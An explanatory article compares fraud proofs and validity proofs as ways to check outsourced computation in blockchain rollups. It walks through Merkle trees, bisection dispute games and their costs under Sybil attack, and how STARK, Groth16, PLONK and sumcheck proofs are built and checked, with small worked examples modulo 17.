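# Fraud proofs and validity proofs: two ways to check a computation someone else ran

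## The problem both designs solve

Fraud proofs and validity proofs let one party accept the result of a computation that another party ran, without rerunning it. With fraud proofs, a posted result stands unless someone shows within a fixed time that it is wrong. With validity proofs, a result is accepted only if it comes with a short cryptographic proof that it is correct. Both methods grew out of complexity theory and are now used at scale in rollups. A rollup is a blockchain that executes its transactions on its own machines and posts the data and the claimed results to a base chain, usually Ethereum.

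A verifier wants the output of a program but lacks the resources to run it. A worker runs the program instead, and the verifier must accept or reject the result without any reason to trust the worker. Both have already agreed on the program and the input, so only the output is in question. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) writes such a claim as a quadruple (M, x, y, t), which is true when the machine M, started on input x, produces output y after t steps.

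The program M must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same output. Otherwise two honest workers could report different outputs, and no procedure could identify a liar because neither would have lied. A correct proof of the claim establishes only what M outputs, so it does not show that M is well written.

Verifiers are weak for different reasons. Someone who queries a large AI model through a cloud service lacks the hardware to run it at home. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. On a blockchain, the verifier is a smart contract, a program stored on the chain. Running it is expensive because every full node of the network repeats its computation. Rollups reduce this expense. In *An Incomplete Guide to Rollups* (2021), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote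 that a standard token transfer cost about 45,000 gas on Ethereum itself and under 300 gas inside a rollup. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum prices computation and storage.

### Hashes, Merkle trees and state roots

A rollup may have millions of accounts, and storing or updating them all in the contract would be too expensive, so the contract stores a hash instead. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. If H is collision-resistant, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. A party that publishes H(d) is then committed to d, because it cannot feasibly produce different data with the same hash later.

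A Merkle tree applies this to a long list so that a party can reveal one item without sending the rest. For example, a rollup might have four accounts, with 50 tokens for Alice, 20 for Bob, 5 for Carol and 25 for Dan. Hashing each entry gives a, b, c and d. Hashing these in pairs gives p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d), and hashing p and q together gives the root, r = H(p, q). Somebody who holds only r can check Bob's balance, given Bob's entry and the two hashes a and q. They compute b from the entry, then H(a, b), then H(H(a, b), q), and compare the result with r. The two extra hashes are a Merkle proof. Its length grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts, so a tree of a million accounts needs about twenty hashes.

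The state root is the root of the tree over everything in the rollup, including the balances and the code of its contracts. If Alice sends Bob 10 tokens, her entry becomes 40 and his becomes 30, which changes a, b, p and the root, but not q. A batch of such transactions takes the rollup from an old state root to a new one. In Micali's notation, M is the rollup's rules for executing transactions, x is the old state and the batch, and y is the new state. The contract on the base chain has only the roots of the two states.

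### One withdrawal

Suppose Alice wants her remaining 40 tokens back on Ethereum. She deposited them there earlier, and the rollup's contract on Ethereum has held them since. (Such contracts hold a good deal of money: the one for Arbitrum One, a large rollup, had about $3.4 billion in October 2024, according to Arbitrum.)

According to Base's *Withdrawals*, the standard way to withdraw money from Base, a rollup run by the exchange Coinbase, takes three transactions. Alice first sends a withdrawal transaction on the rollup, which records her request in the rollup's state. After someone posts the corresponding root to Ethereum, Alice or anyone acting for her sends the Ethereum contract a Merkle proof that the state behind that root includes her request. Seven days later, a third transaction releases the money.

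The Merkle proof shows that Alice's request matches the root, but not that the root is correct. Suppose Dan posts the root and, instead of executing the batch, builds a tree in which he holds all 100 tokens and the others hold none. He can then give a valid Merkle proof for a withdrawal of 100 tokens. *An Incomplete Guide to Rollups* likewise notes that if people could post any root they liked without consequences, they could transfer every coin in the rollup to themselves. The contract has not executed the batch, so it has no correct root to compare with Dan's, but it must still either release the tokens or refuse.

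Dan is acting as the proposer, the party that posts a claimed result. A challenger recomputes claimed results and disputes the false ones. A prover produces a cryptographic proof of a result. One party may hold several of these roles. A rollup may also require a bond, a deposit that its owner forfeits if the claim behind it is false. For Arbitrum One, the recommended bond is 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and the proposer can take it back once the contract confirms the result.

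Alice is waiting for finality, the point after which the verifier will not reverse an accepted result. The contract also needs safety, which means that it accepts no false result, and liveness, which means that it keeps accepting true ones. Either is easy to achieve alone. A contract could stay safe by never paying anybody, or stay live by paying everybody until Dan had taken all its money. Both designs also require the proposer to publish the batch data. Without it, challengers could not recompute the result, and users could not rebuild the state they need to prove their balances.

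### Two rules for accepting a result

One simple solution is to have a fixed committee sign each root and to pay withdrawals once enough members have signed. Many sidechains, which are separate blockchains with a bridge to the base chain, work roughly this way, and their users have to trust the committee. Arbitrum distinguishes its own kind of rollup from sidechains on the grounds that anyone can dispute a false claim and win, so the safety of withdrawals does not depend on a trusted group. The two designs use different rules to avoid relying on a committee.

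The contract can accept the new root unless someone refutes it in time. It records the root as provisional and opens a challenge window. If nobody wins a dispute against the root before the window closes, the root becomes final. If somebody does, the contract discards that root and everything built on it.

With validity proofs, the contract accepts a new root only if it comes with a valid proof. The contract checks the proof against the old root, the new root and a commitment to the batch. If the check succeeds, the new root replaces the old one immediately. If it fails, nothing changes.

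Rollups that follow the first rule are called optimistic rollups, and those that follow the second are called ZK ("zero-knowledge") rollups. In May 2026, the data site growthepie listed Arbitrum One, OP Mainnet and Base among the optimistic rollups, and zkSync Era, Linea and Starknet among the ZK rollups (Seidl, *What is the difference between a ZK rollup and an Optimistic rollup?*). On a ZK rollup, Alice still asks to leave and gives the contract a Merkle proof that her request was in a batch, but she skips the wait because the contract checks the root before it handles her request.

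The rules differ most when nobody does anything. StarkWare, a company that builds validity-proof systems and argues for them, objects that under fraud proofs silence counts as approval. This is true. If every challenger is offline for the whole challenge window, Dan's root becomes final and he takes the money, which is a failure of safety. Under the second rule silence leaves the money where it is. Dan gets nothing, but Alice cannot leave either until some prover turns up, and that is a failure of liveness. (If no proposer posts any roots at all, withdrawals stop under both rules.)

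If the dispute procedure works as designed, a malicious challenger cannot overturn an honest proposer's true result. *An Incomplete Guide to Rollups* states that nobody can construct a valid fraud proof against a correctly executed batch, and that one always exists against an incorrectly executed batch if all the earlier batches were correct. A challenger who finds several bad batches should therefore attack the earliest. For a long computation, the contract still needs a way to judge the dispute without re-executing everything. The usual method is bisection, which narrows the disagreement to a single step.

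Both rules use cryptography. Merkle proofs appear under both, and StarkWare notes that the same proof systems can serve either design, because a challenger can use one to show that a posted root is wrong and a prover can use one to show that a root is right. The designs differ in which claim needs a proof, and when.

The name "zero-knowledge" is used loosely for rollups. Strictly, a zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Most ZK rollups don't have this secrecy. They publish enough data for anybody to rebuild the state, as Ethereum's documentation page *Zero-knowledge rollups* explains, and they use the proofs because they are short and quick to check. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the evidence for a statement, but the contract needs the statement itself, which is that this batch leads from this root to that one. The page is therefore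 not quite right to derive the name from proving a statement without revealing it. StarkWare prefers "validity rollup", which is more accurate but less common. Checking can also work without any secrecy. In the AI protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, the server reveals some of the model's internal values, and the client uses them to test whether the server ran the right model.

### Where the two designs come from

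The first rule comes from refereed games, in which two provers argue opposite sides before a weak verifier, and the one who is right follows the protocol honestly. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced the model, and Feige and Kilian (1997) worked out how powerful it is in *Making Games Short*. As Kol and Raz (2014) summarise the result in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, an efficient verifier can settle exactly the problems solvable with polynomial memory if it has one round of questions, and exactly those solvable in exponential time if it has polynomially many rounds. The provers in these games have unlimited computing power, which real servers lack. In *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) adapted the idea to a practical setting as refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more servers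 and gets the correct answer as long as one of them is honest. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), the same three researchers gave a protocol that needs only logarithmically many rounds and a collision-resistant hash function. They built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on live clouds. Anchuri and colleagues trace the bisection procedure of Arbitrum and Optimism to this line of work.

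The other line of research also began with Joe Kilian. His *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (1992) presented what *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) calls the first succinct argument, a proof whose messages are far shorter than the evidence behind it. The prover writes a long proof in a redundant format that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places. It commits to this proof with a Merkle tree, then reveals only the places the verifier picks. The scheme needs no cryptography beyond collision-resistant hashing, but the verifier has to interact with the prover. Micali removed the interaction by using a hash function, idealised as a random oracle, to replace the verifier's random choices, so that the proof becomes a single string anyone can check later. He required that nobody could in practice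 find a proof of a false statement, and that checking time grow only as a power of the logarithm of the computing time. For a trillion steps, the base-two logarithm is about 40. He required the prover's work only to stay within a polynomial of the work of the original computation, a loose limit that can leave proofs expensive to produce.

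## How a disputed result is checked

Suppose Carol executes the batch herself and gets a different root from the one Dan posted. She posts her root with a bond, so the contract holds two incompatible claims. It cannot run the batch to find out which is true. But if two runs of a deterministic program start in the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step after which they differ. Re-executing that step is enough to expose a false claim, so most of an interactive dispute consists of finding the step.

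The two sides carry out the search, and the contract only enforces the rules. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) proposed a "verification game" of this kind for Ethereum in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*. Each round of the game covers a smaller part of the computation than the last.

### Narrowing the dispute to one step

Say the batch takes 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) steps on a simple virtual machine. Carol and Dan each hash the machine's state after every step, build a Merkle tree over the 2^40 hashes, and post its root. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) calls this root a computation hash. Unlike a state root, which covers only the state at the end of the batch, a computation hash commits whoever posts it to the state after every step.

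In the first round, each side posts the two hashes directly below its root, one for each half of the run. The contract hashes each pair to check that it gives the root that side posted before, so neither side can change its account. It then compares the two left-hand hashes. If the hashes differ, Carol and Dan disagree about some state in the first half. If the hashes match, they agree on the whole first half, so the disagreement must be in the second. The next round repeats the process on the disputed half.

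The table follows a run of only 16 steps, in which Dan's record first differs from Carol's at state 11.

| Round | States in dispute | Left half | Do the left-hand hashes match? | States kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 1–8 | Yes | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 9–12 | No | 9–12 |
| 3 | 9–12 | 9–10 | Yes | 11–12 |
| 4 | 11–12 | 11 | No | 11 |

After four rounds, the two sides have agreed on state 10 and disagreed about state 11, so the contract has to execute only the step between them. A dispute over a run of 2^40 steps takes 40 rounds.

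The contract still has only the hash of the last agreed state, and the full state may fill gigabytes. But that hash can be the root of a Merkle tree over the machine's registers and memory. If the disputed instruction adds two numbers, one side sends the contract the instruction and the two numbers, with Merkle proofs that they belong to the agreed state. The contract checks the proofs, does the addition, computes the tree's new root with the sum in place, and compares it with the hashes that Carol and Dan gave for the next state. For a memory of 2^30 words, each proof contains 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. *Specular* (2022) describes the same use of Merkle trees in earlier protocols, where they let a weak client emulate a step without holding the whole state. The machine's specification must define every operation down to the last bit, because otherwise two honest parties could disagree about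 a step. This is a real difficulty in disputes over neural networks.

Both sides can shorten the search by posting more hashes in each round. Instead of the two hashes below the disputed one, each side posts the sixteen hashes four levels below it, and the contract picks the first of the sixteen parts on which they differ. Each round replaces four rounds of halving, so a run of 2^40 steps takes 10 rounds instead of 40. With halving, each side posts 64 bytes per round, or 2,560 bytes in all, and the contract checks them by computing one hash per side per round, or 40 per side in all. With sixteen parts, each side posts 512 bytes per round, or 5,120 in all, which is twice as much, and the contract computes 15 hashes per side per round, or 150 per side in all.

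Using fewer moves can be a good trade, because somebody may delay each one. L2BEAT, a site that analyses rollups, gives an example from chains that settle their disputes on Arbitrum One instead of Ethereum. The operator that orders Arbitrum One's transactions could once delay each transaction by up to 24 hours. A dispute takes about 60 moves, so the operator could have stretched it over 60 days, far beyond the seven days that such a chain might allow. Arbitrum has since added a limited allowance for delays, which shrinks as the operator uses it.

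### Why the true record wins

Carol has executed the batch correctly, so every hash in her tree belongs to a true state. When the search ends, she and Dan agree on one state and disagree on the next. Carol's versions of both states are true, so Dan's version of the second is false, and the contract gets Carol's hash when it executes the step. Dan could avoid this only by finding two different states or histories with the same hash, which is infeasible if the hash function is collision-resistant.

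The search works however Dan constructs his false record. It ends at the last leaf if he executes the batch correctly until the last step and then gives himself everybody's tokens, and at the first leaf if he fills the tree with random hashes.

The original protocol of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum is more permissive. As Nehab and colleagues describe it, each side commits at the start only to the final state, and the two then search for the point where they first disagreed. Dan can therefore invent the intermediate states as he goes, but this doesn't help him either. In each round, the two sides agree on the state at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the state at its end. If Dan gives the true hash for the midpoint, the second half begins with a true state and ends with his false one. If he gives a false hash, the same holds for the first half. Either way, the stretch gets shorter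 and still contains a false step, until only that step is left.

The argument also applies when Dan has posted a true result and Carol challenges it maliciously. It does not cover a dispute between two liars, which one of them can win because refuting the loser's claim does not prove the winner's. An honest party can also lose by failing to answer in time, so the deadline rules matter a great deal.

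### What a dispute costs

The contract's work grows with the logarithm of the length of the run, plus the logarithm of the size of the state for the final step. A batch twice as long adds one round of halving. The challenger's work grows in proportion to the length of the batch, because Carol has to execute all of it to find out whether there is anything to dispute. In the original protocol, she may then need intermediate states again, but she can recompute them instead of storing them all. If she keeps the last agreed state and runs forward from it to each midpoint, she executes at most half the batch in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on, for a total of less than one further run.

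A computation hash over every step is slow to build because, according to Nehab and colleagues, updating the hash of the state takes several orders of magnitude more work than executing a simple instruction. One remedy is to hash the state less often. If Carol hashes it once every 2^20 steps, her tree has 2^20 leaves, and 20 rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a stretch of 2^20 steps. Both sides then build a second tree for that stretch alone, with a leaf for each step, and search it in another 20 rounds. Carol computes about two million state hashes instead of a trillion. Arbitrum's dispute protocol, BoLD, works on this principle. According to L2BEAT, the sides search in levels, finding first the disputed block, then a large step within it, then a single small step, and whoever opens a claim at one of these levels puts up a small additional stake.

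Using several levels has a weakness, because the first tree doesn't commit to the states between its checkpoints. Both sides have to make new commitments at the next level, and an attacker can enter new false claims there. Dave, the dispute protocol that Nehab and colleagues designed at the rollup project Cartesi, has a single level. Each step contains enough instructions that hashing the state after every step is practical. The contract can't execute a step that large, so one side gives it a small validity proof of the step instead.

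Challengers routinely re-execute the computation, but the rest of this work is needed only when somebody starts a dispute. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected disputes to happen rarely, if at all, provided the penalties for wrong answers and baseless challenges were high enough.

### The guarantee with one honest server

*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) proves that a client who gives a computation to several servers gets the correct result if at least one server is honest. The guarantee requires no blockchain, covers any efficiently computable function, and fails only if someone breaks the hash function. If nine of ten servers return the same false answer, a majority vote accepts it, while the refereed protocol returns the honest tenth server's answer. If all ten return the same false answer, there is no disagreement to investigate, so the client accepts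 it.

If the servers agree, neither they nor the client do any extra computation, according to *Specular*. If they disagree, the overhead is polylogarithmic in the size of the computation, so it grows as a power of the logarithm. The theorem models the computation as a Turing machine, and the Quin prototype adapts it to x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and many servers. After testing the prototype, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum judged the protocol efficient for both the servers and the client.

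Another protocol needs only one round and is secure even against servers with unlimited computing power. It covers a much smaller class of computations than bisection does, roughly those that parallelise extremely well, so it can't replace bisection for ordinary programs.

### Many false claimants

On an open blockchain, an attacker can enter a dispute under any number of fake identities, called Sybils, and post a different false claim with each. The guarantee still holds in principle, but the honest party may have to win so many disputes that it runs out of money, computing power or time.

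Canetti, Riva and Rothblum suggested two ways to handle several servers, but both scale badly when many players are dishonest. In the first, each round eliminates one dishonest player. Nehab and colleagues estimate that the moves of a match on Ethereum take about two hours if nobody stalls, so a million Sybils (fake identities) would occupy the contract for more than two centuries. In the second, every player disputes every incompatible claim in a single round, so the honest player would have to fight a million matches at once.

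In a tournament, false claims can eliminate each other. If the contract pairs up all the claims and drops the loser of each match, about a million claims shrink to one in 20 rounds. This would be unsafe with the original protocol. An attacker could post the true final state under one of its names, then eliminate it by giving false intermediate states in the dispute and losing on purpose.

The computation hash closes this loophole. Every move must fit the tree behind the posted root, so nobody can post the true root and then defend it falsely. Nehab and colleagues write that "computation hashes reveal lies instead of just liars". An attacker can still post the true root and stay silent, but the contract accepts moves for a claim from anyone, so any honest party can take over its defence, and strangers can share the work without trusting each other.

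When a player doesn't move, the contract cannot tell whether the player is refusing to or an attacker is keeping the player's transactions off the chain. Teutsch and Reitwießner assumed that nobody could censor individual transactions. Nehab and colleagues assume that an attacker can censor them for one week in total, the usual assumption for Ethereum. If every move had to allow for that week, a match could last several dozen weeks. A chess clock, which gives each side one time budget for the whole match, reduces the maximum to a little over two weeks. But in a plain knockout tournament, the honest claim needs a new time budget in every round. For PRT, an earlier tournament by Nehab and Teixeira, this adds up to an estimated 22 weeks against an attacker who spends 3 million ETH on false claims, even in a version with a single level.

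Dave allows for the week of censorship across the entire dispute. In the recommended setting, it sorts the claims into groups of four and matches each claim against the other three at the same time. A round lasts 18 hours, with two hours for the moves and an eight-hour grace period for each side. When a claim fails to win its group, the contract records the failure and keeps the claim in the dispute. An attacker must spend eight hours of censorship to make the honest claim fail once, and a week contains 21 such periods, so Dave eliminates a claim after 21 failures.

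The contract also groups the claims, putting those with similar numbers of failures together. If the attacker could choose the groups, it would let half of its claims lose repeatedly to the other half. When the first half had dropped out, the second would still have no failures, and the attacker could split the remaining claims in the same way.

Nehab and colleagues proved that a dispute among N claims, with groups of G and elimination after K failures, always takes fewer than 13K + log_G N + 2√(K log_G N) rounds. This bound grows at most logarithmically with N, but it is loose. For a million claims and the recommended setting, it comes to about 312 rounds, or 234 days. Their practical estimate is much lower and comes from a computer search that tried every possible attacker strategy in disputes of up to 4,096 claims, for a selection of settings. One simple strategy always caused at least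 as much delay as any other. If it is also the worst strategy in larger disputes, the delay grows slowly, from 22 days for 16 Sybils to 35 days for a million and 43 days for more than four billion.

These delays assume that the attacker never censors anyone. If the attacker also censors for the full week, a million Sybils can delay the result for 50 days, longer than the five-week maximum in the paper's conclusion. A variant that measures lost time directly instead of counting failures would reduce this to 28 days, but its worst case is still a conjecture.

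The Dave paper sets the bond at 3 ETH, so a million false claims cost the attacker 3 million ETH. The defender needs only about 10 ETH, including 7 ETH for transactions, and gets it back afterwards because the attacker's bonds cover the expenses. *Best of Both Worlds?*, a later post by Teixeira and a co-author, gives lower requirements of a laptop and a 1 ETH bond, which the honest participant always recovers.

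BoLD also uses commitments to the history of the run, but it has no tournament. The defenders of the true claim have to answer all the false ones in parallel. Disputes therefore add at most one further challenge period, and in return the defenders need far more capital. Nehab and colleagues compare the designs under an attack that costs 3 million ETH:

| Design | Bond | Defender's other expenses | Delay |
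|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks |
| PRT, one level | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 ETH | 3,000 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 ETH | 461,539 ETH | 1 week |

A defender who wins recovers the bond and expenses, but must have the money available during the dispute. In BoLD with three levels, an attacker who can spend about 6.5 times as much as the defenders could exhaust their funds and get a false result accepted. Defenders need more money under Optimism's protocol, which requires a bond for every move: at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose.

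Nehab and colleagues, who designed Dave, made this comparison assuming an attacker willing to risk billions of dollars. They consider such an attack conceivable because BoLD was protecting almost twice that amount when they wrote. Against a weaker attacker, BoLD has the advantage of speed, since Alice would wait one extra week for her 40 tokens but might wait five under Dave. Dave's advantage is that Carol could defend the true result on her own, whereas under BoLD she would probably have to pool her money with others.

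## How a validity proof is made and checked

In a dispute, the contract finds the false step by comparing Carol's record with Dan's. With a validity proof, it has only one record. It can't check all trillion steps, and checking a few at random would almost certainly miss a single false one. The prover therefore encodes the record redundantly, as in Kilian's protocol, so that one false step changes nearly every entry and a few random checks are enough.

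### The trace and its constraints

The prover runs the program and records every intermediate state in a table called the execution trace. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes the usual layout, which has a row for each processor clock cycle and a column for each register. Other tables hold the memory and common operations such as hashing.

The rules of the machine become equations between entries of the table, known as constraints. For an instruction that adds two registers, *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) gives the constraint that the result equals the sum of the two inputs modulo 2^32. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, typically the integers modulo a prime p, where one can divide by anything except zero. Since p is not 2^32, the prover adds a carry k to the row. The constraints a + b = c + 2^32·k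 and k(k − 1) = 0 then leave only one possible c, provided that a, b and c are 32-bit numbers and p is large enough that nothing wraps around. (Systems with smaller primes split each number into pieces.)

Lookup constraints enforce the ranges by requiring each number or piece to appear in a fixed list of permitted values. According to *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026), they also keep the separate tables consistent. For example, a value the processor reads from memory must be the one it last wrote there.

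If every constraint holds, the first row contains the agreed input and the last row contains the claimed output, then the output is correct.

### A proof modulo 17

LambdaClass' *Diving DEEP FRI in the STARK world* works through a computation small enough to check by hand, which starts with 3 and squares it three times. All arithmetic here and below is modulo 17. The trace has one column, with the values 3, 9, 13 and 16. Suppose Carol wants to prove that the output is 16.

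Carol first turns the column into a polynomial. She labels the four rows 1, 13, 16 and 4, which are the successive powers of 13, and finds the polynomial of degree at most 3 that takes the trace's values at those labels:

t(x) = 13x³ + 2x² + 16x + 6

Each label is 13 times the one before, so if t(x) is the value in one row, t(13x) is the value in the next. The squaring rule therefore says that the polynomial

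c(x) = t(13x) − t(x)²

is zero at 1, 13 and 16. (No row follows the one labelled 4.) That is true exactly when c is a multiple of Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 13)(x − 16). Carol can thus prove all three steps at once by producing a quotient q with c(x) = Z(x)·q(x), and hers is q(x) = x³ + 12x² + 9x + 16. The input and output work the same way, since t(x) − 3 must be divisible by x − 1, and t(x) − 16 by x − 4.

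She evaluates t and q at eight further points and commits to the values with Merkle trees. Only then does the verifier pick a random point, say 8, and ask for t(8), t(13·8) = t(2), and q(8). Carol answers 16, 14 and 8. The left side of the equation is 14 − 16² = 13. On the right, Z(8) is 8, and 8·8 = 64 = 13, so the check succeeds. (Real systems first combine all their constraints into a single polynomial with random coefficients, so that one check covers them all.)

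Dan claims that the output is 5, with the trace 3, 9, 13, 5. His polynomial is 2x³ + 9x² + 10x + 16, which agrees with Carol's at 1, 13 and 16. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, so his differs from hers everywhere else. One false entry out of four has therefore changed all eight values in the Merkle tree.

Dan's c(x) equals 6 at x = 16 instead of 0, so Z doesn't divide it. If he divides anyway and drops the remainder, the two sides of c(x) = Z(x)·q(x) are 4 and 3 at x = 8, and the verifier rejects. A more careful choice of q would improve his chances only slightly. Whatever q he commits to, c(x) − Z(x)·q(x) has degree at most 6 and is not zero everywhere, because it equals 6 at x = 16. It therefore has at most six zeros, so Dan passes at no more than 6 of the 17 possible points. In general, a false trace passes with probability at most the polynomial's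 degree divided by the size of the field.

This bound fails if Dan knows the point before he commits, because he could then pick a q that has the right value there. It also fails if his tables don't come from polynomials of low degree. He could fill q's table with c(x)/Z(x), point by point, without ever choosing a polynomial q, and every check on the table would succeed.

The verifier rules out such tables with a low-degree test, usually FRI. The prover splits a polynomial into its even and odd powers. The verifier then picks a random multiplier, and the prover adds that multiple of the odd part to the even part. Each fold halves both the degree and the length of the table. In the example from LambdaClass, 15x³ + 15x + 1 on eight points becomes 9y + 10 on four points, with y = x², and then the constant 3. The verifier opens a few entries at random and checks the folds. The entries at 10 and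 7 (which is −10) must combine to give the entry at 15, which is 10². If a table is far from every low-degree polynomial, many of its entries will fail this check. The same test covers Carol's answers about the point 8, because (t(x) − 16)/(x − 8) is a polynomial only if t(8) is 16.

A contract can't conveniently exchange these messages with the prover or choose numbers that nobody can predict. As in Micali's protocol, the prover therefore replaces each random choice with a hash of everything sent so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. If Dan changes his commitment, the point changes too, but he can now try different commitments on his own computer until he gets a point that lets him pass the check. According to eth-act's *Security Considerations*, if each attempt works with probability p, then n attempts succeed with probability at most n·p. Modulo 17, Dan would need about three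 attempts.

### Making the error negligible

A proof system has 128 bits of security if an attacker's chance of success, divided by the time spent, is at most 2^-128. For scale, eth-act points to the hardest Bitcoin block known as of 2025, whose hash begins with 97 zero bits. Such a hash takes about 2^97 attempts on average to find.

A larger field makes a false trace less likely to pass the check at a random point. SP1, a widely used proof system from the company Succinct, computes modulo a 31-bit prime, which suits ordinary processors. It makes its random choices from an extension field, listed in docs.rs' *SP1Proof*, whose elements each consist of four such numbers, giving about 2^124 elements. With a field of this size, a system like the toy one with a constraint polynomial of degree 2^24 would accept a false trace with probability at most 2^24/2^124, or 2^-100.

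In the low-degree test, the verifier must open enough random positions, called queries. docs.rs' *FriConfig* describes a configuration that aims for 100 bits of security with 84 queries, each of which halves a cheating prover's chance of passing. The other 16 bits come from grinding, in which the prover must find a number that, hashed with the rest of the proof, gives 16 leading zero bits. This takes about 65,000 attempts. An honest prover does it once, but Dan has to repeat it for every commitment he tries.

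The assumption that each query halves the chance of missing a bad table was a conjecture, and Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved several conjectures of this kind. That configuration now uses 94 queries to be safe, though this still doesn't prove 100 bits of security. Under one of the proven bounds in *soundcalc*, the Ethereum Foundation's tool for estimating security levels, a query on a table with twofold redundancy may miss a bad table with probability √½, or about 71%. Each query then adds half a bit of security, so 84 bits require 168 queries. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* accordingly estimates that moving to proven security doubles the proof size and the verifier's time but hardly changes the prover's time.

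L2BEAT lists the current version of SP1, Hypercube, at 98 bits of proven security. The Ethereum Foundation wants more for proofs of Ethereum's own blocks. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) set targets of 100 provable bits by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of that year. The foundation later moved the second deadline to early December.

### The families of proof systems

Proof systems differ in how they commit to polynomials and in how they check the constraints. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes these choices as largely independent, so families of proof systems overlap.

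The toy proof is a STARK ("scalable transparent argument of knowledge"), a type of proof that commits with Merkle trees. STARKs need only a hash function and, as far as anyone knows, resist quantum computers. Their proofs are long because each query adds Merkle proofs.

Pairing-based SNARKs ("succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge") commit with points on an elliptic curve. (The term SNARK often covers STARKs too.) In a system such as Groth16, a setup procedure picks a random number s in advance for the verifier's check, publishes curve points that encode s, s², s³ and so on, and destroys s. Carol can combine these points into an encoding of t(s) without learning s. An operation called a pairing lets the verifier multiply two encoded values and compare the product with a third, so the verifier can check an equation like c(s) = Z(s)·q(s) without knowing s either. A proof is only a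 few curve points, however long the computation was. But anyone who kept s could forge proofs, just as Dan could if he knew that the verifier would pick 8.

To reduce this risk, many people contribute randomness to the setup, and s stays secret if at least one of them destroys their share. Groth16 needs a new setup for each circuit, that is, for each set of constraints. PLONK, in its usual form, can use one setup for many circuits. For PLONK, SP1 relies on a ceremony that Aztec ran in 2019 with 176 participants, according to L2BEAT. Succinct's *Proof Types* states that PLONK requires no trusted setup, but then names the same ceremony. PLONK avoids only the need for a separate setup for each circuit.

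The figures for Groth16 and PLONK below come from Succinct's documentation, and those for STARKs from *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025).

| Proof | Setup | Size | Cost of checking on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | One per circuit | About 260 bytes | About 270,000 gas |
| PLONK | One for many circuits | About 868 bytes | About 300,000 gas |
| STARK | None | Tens of kilobytes | Higher, in proportion to size |

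Checking a Groth16 proof uses about as much gas as six Ethereum token transfers, at Buterin's figure of 45,000 gas per transfer, whether the batch holds ten transactions or ten thousand. The STARK figure can be too low for systems with proven security, since the foundation's two targets allow proofs of up to 600 and 300 KiB.

Sumcheck-based systems check the constraints differently, using the sumcheck protocol to prove that a long list of numbers has a certain total. Say Carol wants to show that 3, 9, 13 and 16 add up to 7 modulo 17. She groups them as (3, 9) and (13, 16) and sends the total of the first members, 16, and of the second members, 25 = 8. The verifier checks that 16 + 8 = 7 and picks a random r, say 2. Each pair (a, b) becomes a + r(b − a), which gives 15 and 2. The new total should be 16 + 2(8 − 16) = 0, which matches 15 + 2 = 17 = 0. If Dan started with a false total, he would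 have to send a false subtotal too, and his new total would be right for at most one of the 17 values of r.

Checking a sum of 2^n terms takes n rounds, as in bisection. In each round the verifier checks a random mixture of the two halves, so it needs no opponent to tell it which half to examine. At the end it compares the single remaining value with the prover's commitment.

To check constraints this way, the prover shows that a randomly weighted sum of all the errors in the trace is zero. This avoids the number-theoretic transform, a compute-intensive conversion between representations of a polynomial that many other provers need. Xia and colleagues report that most provers for large AI models use sumcheck because each entry of a matrix product is a sum. SP1 Hypercube combines this style of proof with hash-based commitments, and L2BEAT still classes it as a STARK.

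### Recursion and wrapping

Checking a proof is a computation, so a prover can use a technique called recursion to prove that it ran the check and that the check succeeded. SP1 cuts a long trace into shards of about 2^22 rows, proves them in parallel, and merges the proofs in batches of three or four, with each new proof showing that the ones it merges are valid. If each step took one row, the 2^40-step run from the dispute example would produce about 262,000 shards, and merging their proofs four at a time would leave a single proof after nine rounds. The merged proof has a constant size, whereas the total size of the unmerged proofs grows in proportion to the length of the run.

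Even if each of these parts is sound, the system can be unsound if they are connected incorrectly. In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) therefore ask developers for a security argument that covers the whole structure.

The merged proof is still a STARK, and checking it in a contract would be expensive. Many rollups therefore add a wrapper, a final Groth16 or PLONK proof that the STARK check succeeded, and the contract checks only that proof.

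Proving the whole batch with Groth16 from the start would give an equally small proof, but the prover would be much slower. Groth16, like other elliptic-curve systems, works with numbers of about 256 bits, and a processor needs many operations to multiply two of them. Recent hash-based systems use numbers of 31 to 64 bits. With a wrapper, the faster system proves the trillion steps, and the slower one proves only the short STARK check. The circuit for that check is always the same, so a single Groth16 setup can serve every program. According to Succinct, a PLONK wrapper adds about a minute and a half to SP1's proving time.

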